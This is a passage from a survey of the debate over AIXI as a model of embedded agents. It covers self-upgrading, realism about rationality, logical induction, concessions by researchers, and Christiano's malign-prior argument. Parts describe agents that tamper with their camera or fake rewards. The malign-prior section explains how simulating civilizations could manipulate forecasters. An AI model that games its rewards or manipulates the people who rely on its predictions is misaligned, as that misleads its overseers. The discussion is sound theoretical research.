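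None of these theories repairs AIXI. They assume an accurate model of the world and do not explain how an agent could learn one. They also leave out purely logical connections, such as the one between the choices of two copies of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma. Everitt and colleagues mention updateless decision theory as a more promising approach, but found no explicit formal version of it.

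Wyeth thinks the causal theory, which he attributes to AIXI, may do better against predictors than its critics suppose. A predictor will usually have to run an agent's program to find out what it does, so the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box, and risks only $1,000. Wyeth offers this argument tentatively. It requires the simulated agent to care about money that the original will receive, but AIXI maximizes only the rewards in its own percepts, so it would need a different goal for the argument to apply. Wyeth also grants that causal agents do badly in some worlds where others can read their code.

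### Upgrading the agent

An agent that can rewrite itself could do so to become more capable, as well as to make deals. Bensinger argued in 2014 that AIXI would not intelligently upgrade its own hardware, because it does not regard its reasoning as something the hardware does. Soares pointed out that AIXI's formula assumes it will go on being AIXI. He thought this assumption was fine for such a powerful agent. But a machine that makes itself much more intelligent has to acquire computing resources, change its design and keep its goals stable, and he found no tools in AIXI's theory for studying any of this.

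For the ideal agent, the anonymous specialist's answer that the chip needs no upgrade follows from the formula. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the reward AIXI expects if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and chooses the best actions afterwards. If some other program $\sigma$ took over the same motors and saw the same percepts, then

$$\max_a Q(h,a)\;\ge\;Q(h,\sigma(h))$$

AIXI already plans to take the best action by its own estimate, so it never expects a replacement to choose better.

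The same inequality causes errors in a machine that plans by AIXI's formula but doesn't always choose as well as the formula requires. Suppose the right choice on each task earns 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing. The machine gets 60% of the tasks right, and a new processor would raise this to 90%, so the upgrade is worth 3 points per task on average. But a planner that assumes it will always choose correctly expects 10 points per task with or without the processor, so it would not give up any points to get it.

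Bensinger's claim is still too broad, because some benefits of new hardware show up outside the processor. A slow robot may reach for a ball after it has rolled away. If a faster chip means the ball moves less between actions, an environment program can describe that change, and AIXI can learn that the chip is worth installing. It has no comparable way to represent the benefit of making better choices from the same percepts.

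A commenter proposed that AIXI could represent an upgrade as a successor. In some programs in its mixture, the robot ignores AIXI's actions after a certain moment and obeys another program, so AIXI could value the switch by the reward that program would earn. Another commenter objected that such a successor has to be computable, so it can't be an improved AIXI, and that AIXI has no experience of a switch before the first one happens. The lack of experience is less serious if the agent can watch other robots being upgraded. But even an agent with a perfect model of its successor would still compare it with an exaggerated idea of its own future choices.

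Wyeth agrees with Soares that AIXI is not a model of self-improvement and says that the original theory doesn't cover it. He does not regard this as a reason to abandon the theory, partly because he wants to delay AI systems that improve themselves. He would like to prove that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, and to find the smallest change that would let them. One commenter on Soares's post likewise compared AIXI's limitations to the property that stops a nuclear reactor from running away, which nobody considers a defect. The comparison would be more reassuring if someone had proved that these approximations can't improve themselves, though people could still upgrade a system that doesn't try to upgrade itself.

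The existing theorems about self-modification do not fill the gap. The main theorem in the 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues explains how a realistic agent avoids getting worse, but that agent starts with an optimal policy, so it has no room to improve. The model also does not penalise computing time, so a faster program with the same behaviour has exactly the same value as the old one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine comes closer to self-improvement. It starts with an ordinary program and may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that Schmidhuber's conclusion about goals agrees with Hibbard's, since the machine will change its utility function only if the change has higher expected utility under the current one. But because the machine needs a proof, it faces the difficulty that Fallenstein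 and Soares found in agents that must prove their successors trustworthy.

The 2016 theorems don't cover Soares's game either. They assume that what the agent perceives depends only on its actions in the world, never on how it has modified itself, and Omega violates this assumption by reading eight registers. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some protection from the outside.

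## Whether embedded agents have an exact ideal theory

AIXI's critics and most of its defenders agree that it misdescribes a machine whose surroundings can read, copy or rewrite it. They disagree about whether a correct description could be as exact as AIXI's. If it could, AIXI is either an early version of that exact theory or a mistaken approach to it. If it couldn't, the critics are holding AIXI to a standard that no theory can meet, and AIXI may be the best ideal available.

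It is also possible that no exact theory exists and that AIXI is a poor guide anyway. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, leaned towards this view in an essay. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the belief that ideal rationality has an exact, simple theory. He connected his doubts about this belief to his scepticism about research like MIRI's.

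### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. A physicist can calculate a ball's momentum by multiplying its mass by its velocity, but a biologist can't derive a finch's fitness from a few simpler traits, because it depends on the bird's whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo's realists expect intelligence to be more like momentum.

He listed nine ideas that seem natural to people with this expectation. Four are about the theory of reasoning: that a simple framework describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, that Turing machines and program length are basic to the theory of knowledge, and that evidence determines one correct degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Three more are that a general AI will very likely be an agent, that contradictory beliefs or preferences are a serious fault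 even when they do no visible harm, and that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. The theorem says that ideal reasoners with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. The last two ideas, about ethics, are that some moral reasoning is simply correct, as in mathematics, and that idealized reflection would lead to much the same values whatever arbitrary choices went into it.

Ngo did not claim that all nine were false, but he refused to count AIXI as a simple framework for intelligence, because it works by brute force. He compared AIXI to physics, which underlies biology but isn't a simple description of it.

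Ngo wrote the essay more to explain his doubts than to justify them, but it gives some reasons. Brains are messy, and so are the concepts people think with and the neural networks that come closest to reproducing human abilities. Ngo granted that people cope with many tasks they did not evolve for, which suggests some general principle. But he argued that animals can also thrive in unfamiliar places without fitness having a simple formula.

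He also distrusted extending models of people to far more intelligent agents. Treating people as agents with consistent beliefs and goals predicts their everyday behaviour fairly well. Extending this model that far might be like using Newton's physics near the speed of light, where it needs corrections, or like a caveman reasoning about outer space from his experience of throwing rocks.

The messiness of brains is, by itself, weak evidence against an exact theory of intelligence. As one commenter pointed out, a full explanation of how a bird flies would require enormous detail, but engineers needed little of it to build machines that fly faster. A theory of intelligence might likewise describe what brains achieve without describing how they do it.

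### How exact the theory has to be

Demski reviewed the essay in 2020 and said that it misrepresented people like him. He expected a theory of rationality to be more like the theory of evolution than like mechanics. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness function, but they have built other theories on the concept of fitness, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. In Demski's analogy, MIRI was urging biologists to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics were replying that biologists didn't need it. He also said that giving up realism would hardly change his view of MIRI's research, because he thought nobody could be confident of making an advanced AI safe without understanding agency better.

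Filan was closer to the position Ngo had described. He expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, and said he would otherwise be less interested in AIXI and reflective oracles. The dispute over realism doesn't match the dispute over dualism, since Demski, who uses AIXI as a foil, expected a less exact theory than Filan, who finds AIXI worth studying.

Part of their disagreement was about what "realism" meant. Filan imagined that if realism were false, theories of rationality would be about as precise as explanations of why England industrialized first. Demski rejected that possibility too. Filan later concluded that the essay was no longer fit for its purpose, because he, Demski and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had spent a long discussion using the word in different senses.

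Shah asked how precise a theory must be before people can build on it. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can rely on the answer without thinking about how the chip computes it, but in C the programmer has to remember that a large sum may overflow the space reserved for it. Engineers can stack many such layers only if each one rarely causes surprises in the layer above. If every layer is 99% reliable and failures are independent, a stack of ten works about 90% of the time. At 80%, a stack of two still works 64% of the time, but a stack of ten works only about 11%.

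Shah thought real AI systems were at least two layers above MIRI's theories. The theories would have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce a safe AI. He guessed, with little confidence, that theories of embedded agency would always be too imprecise to support those layers. Filan replied that a theory with known margins of error can support layers that tolerate failures, just as a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. Shah expected the margins to be too wide to be useful.

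Shah doubted that an exact theory would help, and he also doubted that anyone would find a theory precise enough to build on. *Something like realism about rationality* at one point describes him as having only the first doubt.

Ngo revised his position in response to Demski. He separated the question of how lawlike intelligence is from the question of whether "perfect rationality" means anything, and kept the word "realism" for the second. He argued that fitness is a useful concept but doubted that its extreme cases make sense. He wasn't sure whether thinking about organisms that live arbitrarily long would have helped anyone discover evolution. Malthus had arguably done something similar by studying populations over the long term, but the main insights may have come from observing real organisms. Ngo thought a theory of intelligence was more likely to come from studying how intelligence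 works than from studying its limit. This challenges AIXI more seriously than the original essay did, because AIXI is a definition of that limit.

### Simple problems with complicated solutions

Kosoy gave the most direct argument that an exact theory exists. She observed that theories become messier from fundamental physics to biology to economics. She attributed this to their subjects taking more to specify, since nobody should expect a theory to be simpler than the specification of its subject. A general theory of planets should be simpler than a detailed description of Earth, because planets in general take less to specify, and a theory of all possible minds should likewise be simpler than a description of the human brain. She thought rationality was even more fundamental than physics because it includes the rules by which people discover physics.

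Ngo answered that mathematics lets people analyse tic-tac-toe but is much more complicated than tic-tac-toe. Another commenter thought rationality could be basic to knowledge while matter was basic to the world, so rationality need not be simple just because it is "fundamental" in one sense.

Solomonoff's distribution can be defined in one line, which supports Kosoy in the case of a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Her argument is less secure when computing power is limited, because a problem that is easy to state can have a complicated best solution. A commenter gave the example of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps and is easy to describe. A method that takes about $n^{2.8}$ steps is more complicated, and one that takes about $n^{2.4}$ is far more complicated still.

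Kosoy replied that a simple method is enough if the number of steps only has to be some fixed power of $n$. She expected a theory of intelligence to resemble complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with input size. A programmer can learn from complexity theory that a problem is practical only for small inputs, but not which program is best for a particular computer, so a similar theory of intelligence could be exact without specifying what to build.

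In a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo wrote that his position had since changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He also thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Actions, policies and programs

Wyeth doubts that one exact theory can cover everything people want from a theory of agents. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, he separates three problems. Action theory concerns the best action for a decision-maker whose internal workings are sealed off from the world. Policy theory concerns the best rule for choosing actions when the world's response may depend on the rule itself. Agent theory concerns the best thing to build, so it must also cover memory, running time and every other physical effect of the machine. Wyeth originally called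 action theory "decision theory", but renamed it because people use that term for all three. The essay *Coherent care* roughly matches his three problems to three goals of decision theory.

The three problems can have different answers in a single environment. Suppose a robot guards $500 worth of goods in a cellar beside a river. Its battery can power a pump that keeps the water out or a long calculation, but not both. A visitor brings a transparent box containing $10 and a locked opaque box. The visitor has studied the robot's policy and has put $100 in the opaque box only if the policy is to take that box alone. To open the lock, the robot must calculate for an hour, during which the river ruins the goods.

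| What is chosen | What the theory takes into account | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | the boxes' contents are already fixed | both boxes | $10 more than the opaque box alone |
| A policy | the visitor responds to the policy | the opaque box alone | $100 instead of $10 |
| A program | the visitor responds, and calculation uses the battery | the transparent box alone | $10 and a dry cellar |

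The best policy is a bad program here because it gains $100 and loses $500. If an engineer added a second battery, the best program would take the opaque box alone. So the best program depends on a hardware detail that the other two theories leave out. In Wyeth's example, the world is about to flood, and the best thing to build may be a boat, which isn't an agent.

Wyeth concludes that agent theory probably has no solution as general as AIXI, which he considers arguably the general solution to action theory. He recommends starting from action theory's simplifying assumptions and correcting them where they fail. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, he doubts that some problems of embedded agency have precise solutions. He also warns that his reasoning may be motivated, because he fears the situation is hopeless if he is wrong.

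Dependence on hardware does not by itself rule out an exact theory. The formula for momentum is exact even though balls differ in mass, because mass is an input. Filan made a similar point about electromagnetism, which relies on materials science for the properties of particular substances. Orseau and Ring's space-time formula likewise takes the world's laws and the size of the initial program as inputs, and defines the best program exactly. But it doesn't show what the best programs for different machines have in common. Wyeth's argument is therefore persuasive against a theory that is informative about every machine at once, but it doesn't show that an exact theory is impossible.

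AIXI has a milder form of the same problem, since its behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine. Demski raised this as an objection to Filan's hope for a theory as neat as electromagnetism, and Filan admitted that it troubled him.

Wyeth's sequel also proposes three tests of whether a theory will be useful. The theory's conclusions should survive arbitrary changes to its definitions, an agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified, and the theory should have a continuous version that training can improve in small steps. Turing's definition of computation does very well on the first test, because changing the number of symbols on the tape doesn't change what the machine can compute. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction does well on all three tests and AIXI somewhat less well. He expects the space-time model to fail the first, because the best pattern in the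 Game of Life probably looks nothing like the best program on another kind of computer. But a theory can be true and still fail these tests, so they support his choice of research more than his doubt that exact solutions exist.

### What logical induction achieves

Logical induction is the best evidence that limited reasoners can have an exact theory. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each day, a theorem-prover announces more results, and the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 dollar for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays 1 dollar if its statement is true. The traders are programs that must choose their trades in time polynomial in the number of days.

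The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit its prices. A trader $T$ exploits them if the set

$$\{\,W(T_{\le n}) : n\ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n\,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $D_n$ is everything the theorem-prover has announced by day $n$, and $W$ is a way of assigning true or false to all the statements that fits those announcements. $W(T_{\le n})$ is the trader's total profit by day $n$ if $W$ is right. An exploiting trader risks only a limited loss for a chance at unlimited profit.

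The criterion applies to a reasoner's beliefs about distant digits of pi that it hasn't had time to calculate. Suppose that for the digits in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the reasoner sets a price of 20 cents on a share that pays $1 if the digit is 7. A trader sells one share at a time and waits for the result before selling the next. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps the other 10 cents. Its profit grows without limit, so the reasoner's prices can't stay at 20 cents. If no quick calculation can pick out the sevens, the prices settle near 10 cents.

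Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion. They choose each day's prices with a fixed-point theorem, as in the existence proof for reflective oracles. This also lets the reasoner have beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, a statement might say that its own price today is below 50 cents, so a high price would make it false and a low price would make it true. Over time, the reasoner's prices for such statements approach 50 cents.

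The theory covers only beliefs, so it provides no way to compare actions. Its criterion concerns only the long run, so replacing the first million days of prices with nonsense would not violate it. Many different reasoners satisfy the criterion, and it does not rank them. The known algorithm is far too slow to use.

Ngo grouped logical induction with AIXI as a study of intelligence in the limit. Demski disagreed because the theory was meant to account for limited computing power. He thought it treated rationality as a way of improving, not as a perfect state to approach. AIXItl, by contrast, seemed to him like "trying to stuff an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". Both are partly right about logical induction. Each day's prices come from a finite calculation, but the guarantee applies only as the number of days goes to infinity.

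Wyeth regards logical induction as a bounded approximation to Solomonoff induction with some extra guarantees. He finds it hard to see how a continuous version could work, so he doubts that logical induction is necessary for understanding real intelligent systems. He weakly expects that an AI will handle logic better by treating it as a task to perform in a mental workspace than by having logical induction built in.

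### What the missing theory is evidence of

Nobody has found an exact theory that covers all of embedded agency. How strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how likely researchers were to have found one by now if it did. Suppose someone starts at 50% that the theory exists. If researchers had a 10% chance of finding it, their failure lowers that probability to about 47%. If they had a 70% chance, it falls to about 23%. The smaller drop seems more reasonable, because few people have worked on the problem and Demski and Garrabrant did not set out its parts together until 2018.

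Kosoy noted that people built engines before they had thermodynamics and cannons before they had Newton's mechanics, so practical success without a theory doesn't show that no theory exists. Another commenter imagined two early groups of astronomers, one insisting that planets move in circles and the other saying that nature is too complicated for a mathematical rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the true orbits. Ngo replied that the second group might do better on questions such as what makes people happy or what makes a new company succeed.

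The partial successes are more informative than the overall failure. Reflective oracles let agents model one another exactly, but they ignore limits on computing power. Logical induction works within those limits but guarantees nothing by any particular date. The space-time model lets the world affect the agent in any way but does little to specify what a good agent is like. Wyeth combined several of these ideas in self-reflective AIXI, but his proof that the agent would act almost optimally failed, which is some evidence that the ideas are hard to combine. But the grain-of-truth problem also looked like a fundamental obstacle until reflective oracles got around it.

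Orseau and Ring describe environments that each punish one particular agent's code. No agent can be best in all of them, which rules out an exact theory that names one agent as best in every environment. A commenter on Ngo's essay accepted this and hoped instead for simple theories that cover important groups of problems, such as those in which other parties copy or simulate the agent. The commenter expected such a theory for agents that share goals, but thought none could exist for agents whose goals conflict.

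A sceptic such as Shah should change his mind if somebody proved useful guarantees for a small agent within a realistic amount of time, and engineers could then rely on them in systems several layers above the theory. Wyeth similarly suggests that the mathematics of decision theory from five years ago should typically be turning into papers at machine-learning conferences today.

A proof that the best programs for slightly different machines need not share any useful structure should make a realist such as Filan less confident. Filan said that if he rejected realism, he would become more interested in deep learning experiments and less interested in learning theory, and would look for something else that mathematics could describe well. Demski would probably continue much as before, because he justifies the research by how confused people still are about agency, and a proof that no exact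 theory exists would not remove that confusion.

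## What each side has conceded

Universal-AI researchers acknowledged AIXI's dualism before Bensinger published his posts. In 2012, Orseau and Ring wrote that earlier work had in principle computed the agent outside its environment. Orseau went further in a September 2013 interview with MIRI, saying that any intelligent program will be part of the world and computed by it. He added that people who work with robots already knew this, so dropping the dualist assumption was "an obvious thing to do".

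Orseau called AIXI a "tour de force" and thought that approximating it was a very plausible way to build a general AI. In response to the worry that his and Ring's space-time formula is too general to describe agents, he granted that it also covers stones. But he argued that an AI able to copy itself and spread over many machines might also be hard to identify as a single agent.

Hutter, who defined AIXI, accepted the charge of dualism in April 2025, when he and Wyeth called AIXI a Cartesian dualist and set out to prove the failures that critics had asserted. The concession was limited, because the failure they proved applies to joint AIXI rather than to AIXI itself, and it requires an adversary to choose the actions. They also argued that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's having invented a separate mixture of environments for studying Cartesian agents.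 But they conjectured that joint AIXI's mixture sometimes predicts much better than AIXI's because it treats actions as evidence. If they are right, dualism can make AIXI worse even at prediction, where its theory is strongest.

The language became stronger in November 2025, when *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Hutter and others, adopted Demski and Garrabrant's term "embedded agency" and described the change of viewpoint as a conceptual correction with practical benefits. The paper makes this correction by extending AIXI, however, and keeps AIXI's Bayesian mixture and preference for short programs. Hutter used to call AIXI a gold standard, and the paper suggests that AIXI's embedded successor could become one for agents that learn among other agents.

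### Death and damage

Bensinger, one of the critics, conceded in early 2014 that an agent outside the world can still foresee the danger of a falling anvil, by treating its own destruction as a state of the world in which it can earn no more reward. A commenter on his *Bridge Collapse* (2014) had pointed this out. He also accepted that a Cartesian agent could want real paperclips instead of the experience of seeing them, though his dialogue the following month still listed preference solipsism among the signs of AIXI's dualism.

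He did not concede two points. He said that a naturalistic reasoner needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions of its own computation, not just when it will die. He also suspected that a Cartesian agent that wanted paperclips might still tamper with its camera, believing that it was editing reality itself.

Orseau had described the limits of the dualist model to MIRI a few months earlier. He said that a dualist agent can predict that an anvil will destroy its sensors and motors, and that designers can "quite safely" use the dualist framework if the agent's brain is unbreakable, never ages, and is unaffected by drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may compute its actions differently from how it assumes it will. Orseau also expected future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to modify their code. In defending the dualist model, he therefore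 concedes the critics' point about real machines, since none of them meets these conditions.

Hutter's position is harder to document because the report of it is secondhand. Someone who had discussed the anvil problem with him roughly summarized his view in the comments on Bensinger's March 2014 dialogue. According to this summary, Hutter thinks the problem will not matter in practice, because an agent that watches itself through a camera will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. If the summary is accurate, the exception is a large one, because it covers the component whose damage Bensinger thought AIXI could not understand.

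Wyeth conceded more in the post that introduced off-policy AIXI. He wrote that the usual version may eventually destroy itself and cannot represent the idea that it is running on a computer inside its environment. He said AIXI would need some modifications and care to work as an embedded agent. He still thought the philosophical problems with AIXI were overstated and that theories of embedded agency should build on it.

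### AIXI as a foundation

Yudkowsky's most generous remark about Hutter's approach is in the comments on *Bridge Collapse*. Bensinger had worried that Cartesian designs might never become generally intelligent, and that a project with messier methods might succeed first while these "shiny objects" distracted the people best suited to building a safe AI. Yudkowsky replied that Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber were much closer to describing a clean naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power than Eurisko was to AIXI. Eurisko was a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb.

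In one comment, Yudkowsky praised Hutter's method because it starts from an exact definition, whereas a program that modifies itself in an improvised way has no stable properties that anyone can specify. But in the same comment he rejected both AIXI and Solomonoff induction as conceptual foundations. He also thought that anyone who sketched a naturalistic system would see that the problems of dualism were central to stable self-modification.

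In the same discussion, Bensinger said that AIXItl's behaviour is what ultimately matters, and that there would be no need to abandon Solomonoff induction if some crude hack made AIXItl's errors of belief irrelevant. He doubted that any single fix would do. At the start of his March dialogue, he admitted that his previous post had not done much to show that AIXI's problems could resist the obvious patches. He meant the dialogue to fill this gap, and he kept his conclusion.

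In 2014, Soares wrote that AIXI captures "a very general notion of intelligence" and that its failures in his games were no condemnation of it, since Hutter had not designed it for studying self-modification. He left open whether some variant could win the games, and said that MIRI would be glad to work on this with others. He answered "Zero" when a commenter asked how far he was trying to solve naturalized induction, so these concessions only partly concern the separation of agent and world.

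He said he seldom thought about AIXI and would normally have noted that it was not ideal "for all the obvious reasons" and moved on. But he had learned that these reasons were not obvious to everyone, and ignoring AIXI seemed a poor way to form relationships with other researchers. None of this withdraws Bensinger's argument. Soares agreed that there was a problem, but thought it concerned priors rather than induction and said it took up little of his research. He returned to it in his technical report the following year.

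MIRI researchers made a concession in practice in 2015, when their work on reflective AIXI showed that an extension of AIXI could remove a failure they had called fundamental. Wyeth and Hutter say that the presumed failure of joint AIXI had motivated this work. They praise the result but call its reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation, and they don't know how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement. MIRI's later programme of embedded agency concentrated on problems that reflective AIXI doesn't address because of this limitation.

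The critics also became less confident about their own remedy. Demski and Garrabrant questioned whether bridge hypotheses were the right structure, as Bensinger had in 2014. Garrabrant has reportedly said that he does not understand what naturalized agency means. These admissions weaken the case that a replacement for AIXI is close, but they don't make AIXI a better description of a physical agent.

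### Claims that theorems or later work overturned

The clearest retraction on the universal-AI side concerns Self-AIXI. In 2023, Catt, Hutter and colleagues conjectured that the "sensible off-policy" condition in their convergence theorem holds for every reasonable class of hypotheses, except possibly in some exotic cases.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter also co-wrote, disproves the conjecture. The proof covers agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, which for Self-AIXI is one. For any fixed number of steps, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. The paper notes that Wyeth had pointed to the same failure at about the same time, without a rigorous proof.

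The counterexample builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, so it depends on a particular choice of universal machine and doesn't show that Self-AIXI fails for every choice. Meulemans and colleagues also have a positive result for agents that plan further ahead as they age. They gave up the claim that looking one step ahead is generally enough but kept the idea that an agent should learn to predict itself.

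In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau acknowledged a flaw in an earlier repair, the knowledge-seeking agent that he and Ring had recommended because it would not constantly feed itself fake observations. He said that their 2011 version worked only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it might mistake noise for information and stare forever at an untuned television, which "one could well consider" self-delusion. He was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a new agent without this defect. He still held that an agent can fake its rewards but not its knowledge.

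Wyeth's retraction was broader but less specific. His January 2025 defence of AIXI originally promised "rebuttals" of nearly all criticisms, a word he later changed to "responses". In a note now at the top, he calls many of the criticisms roughly correct but insufficiently formal, without specifying which. He suggests in the post that the strongest criticism may be that AIXI contains no ideal model of an agent reflecting on itself. He sympathizes with those who want to set AIXI's details aside and look for a perfect theory of embedded decisions, but he suspects that thinking about one's own thinking soon stops being useful after the first level. He still thinks an "embarrassingly small modification" of AIXI may be enough to overcome or at least patch the problems of embeddedness.

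### The malign prior

The same post dismissed an argument by Christiano that the universal distribution is "malign", meaning that hostile agents inside its hypotheses could manipulate anyone who relied on it. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, published three months later on 4 April 2025, explains the argument with two imaginary universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. People in Predictoria make forecasts with the universal distribution. Adversaria has simple laws, and a civilization that evolves there wants to influence other universes. It runs many simulations of Predictoria that match the real history up to an important decision, and then it changes what happens next in them.

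A program that describes one of these simulations and a program that describes the real Predictoria both fit everything the forecasters have seen, so their weights depend on their lengths. The program for the real Predictoria has to specify where in the universe the observations come from. Solomonoff's prior doesn't favor places where somebody is making predictions over the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so singling out the forecasters' instruments takes extra bits. The program for the simulation saves most of these bits because Adversaria's inhabitants only try to deceive decision-makers, but it has to describe Adversaria's laws.

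Suppose that singling out the instruments takes 100 bits, and that Adversaria's laws and the remaining details take 90. If the programs are otherwise equally long, the hostile one has $2^{10}$ (about a thousand) times the weight of the honest one. The forecasters would then expect whatever Adversaria's inhabitants wanted them to. If Adversaria took 110 bits, the honest program would outweigh the hostile one by the same factor.

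Wyeth had thought that both programs would need the full number of bits to locate the planet, which would make Adversaria an unnecessary addition. Demski, Kosoy, Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat persuaded him otherwise at a conference on agent foundations. He now grants that Solomonoff induction "is not a naturalized inductor", since it does not expect to be run by a computer inside the world. This is a more substantial concession than the change of title, because he accepts the critics' diagnosis and the problem lies in AIXI's beliefs, which a better way of choosing actions would not correct.

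Wyeth did not grant that the manipulation would work. Adversaria would need simple laws, enough computing power for the simulations, and intelligent life that appeared fairly early. Its inhabitants would also have to care a great deal about universes they could never reach, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. Forecasters who kept seeing no interference should eventually stop expecting it, though this might take many years. He guesses that the universal distribution probably isn't malign in practice. Others have taken a similar middle position. In the title of a 2022 post, Charlie Steiner accepted that the prior is malign but added that "It's not a big deal." The post is listed on *Malign Prior Arguments*, a wiki page that Demski last edited in February 2026.

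### Claims that neither side has withdrawn

As of 2026, Yudkowsky's claim that Solomonoff induction cannot serve as a conceptual foundation still conflicts with the universal-AI view. Meulemans, Hutter and their co-authors call Solomonoff induction "arguably the ideal prediction method" for an agent's future actions and percepts. Their version differs somewhat from the theory Yudkowsky rejected, because its hypotheses describe universes that contain the agent. But the hypotheses still have to produce the agent's history of actions and percepts, and the prior still favours short programs that do so. The extension therefore does not adopt Bensinger's proposal to look for the simplest lawful world instead.

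Hutter has not retracted his view that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, and Bensinger has not retracted his view that more data would fail to correct AIXI's picture of itself. The two sides also still disagree about where research should begin. Soares thought models built for self-modification were more useful to MIRI than AIXI, and Demski and Garrabrant hold that embedded agents face problems of a different kind. Wyeth still considers AIXI the natural common starting point, and worries that researchers who each invent a new framework are neglecting the mathematics they already share.
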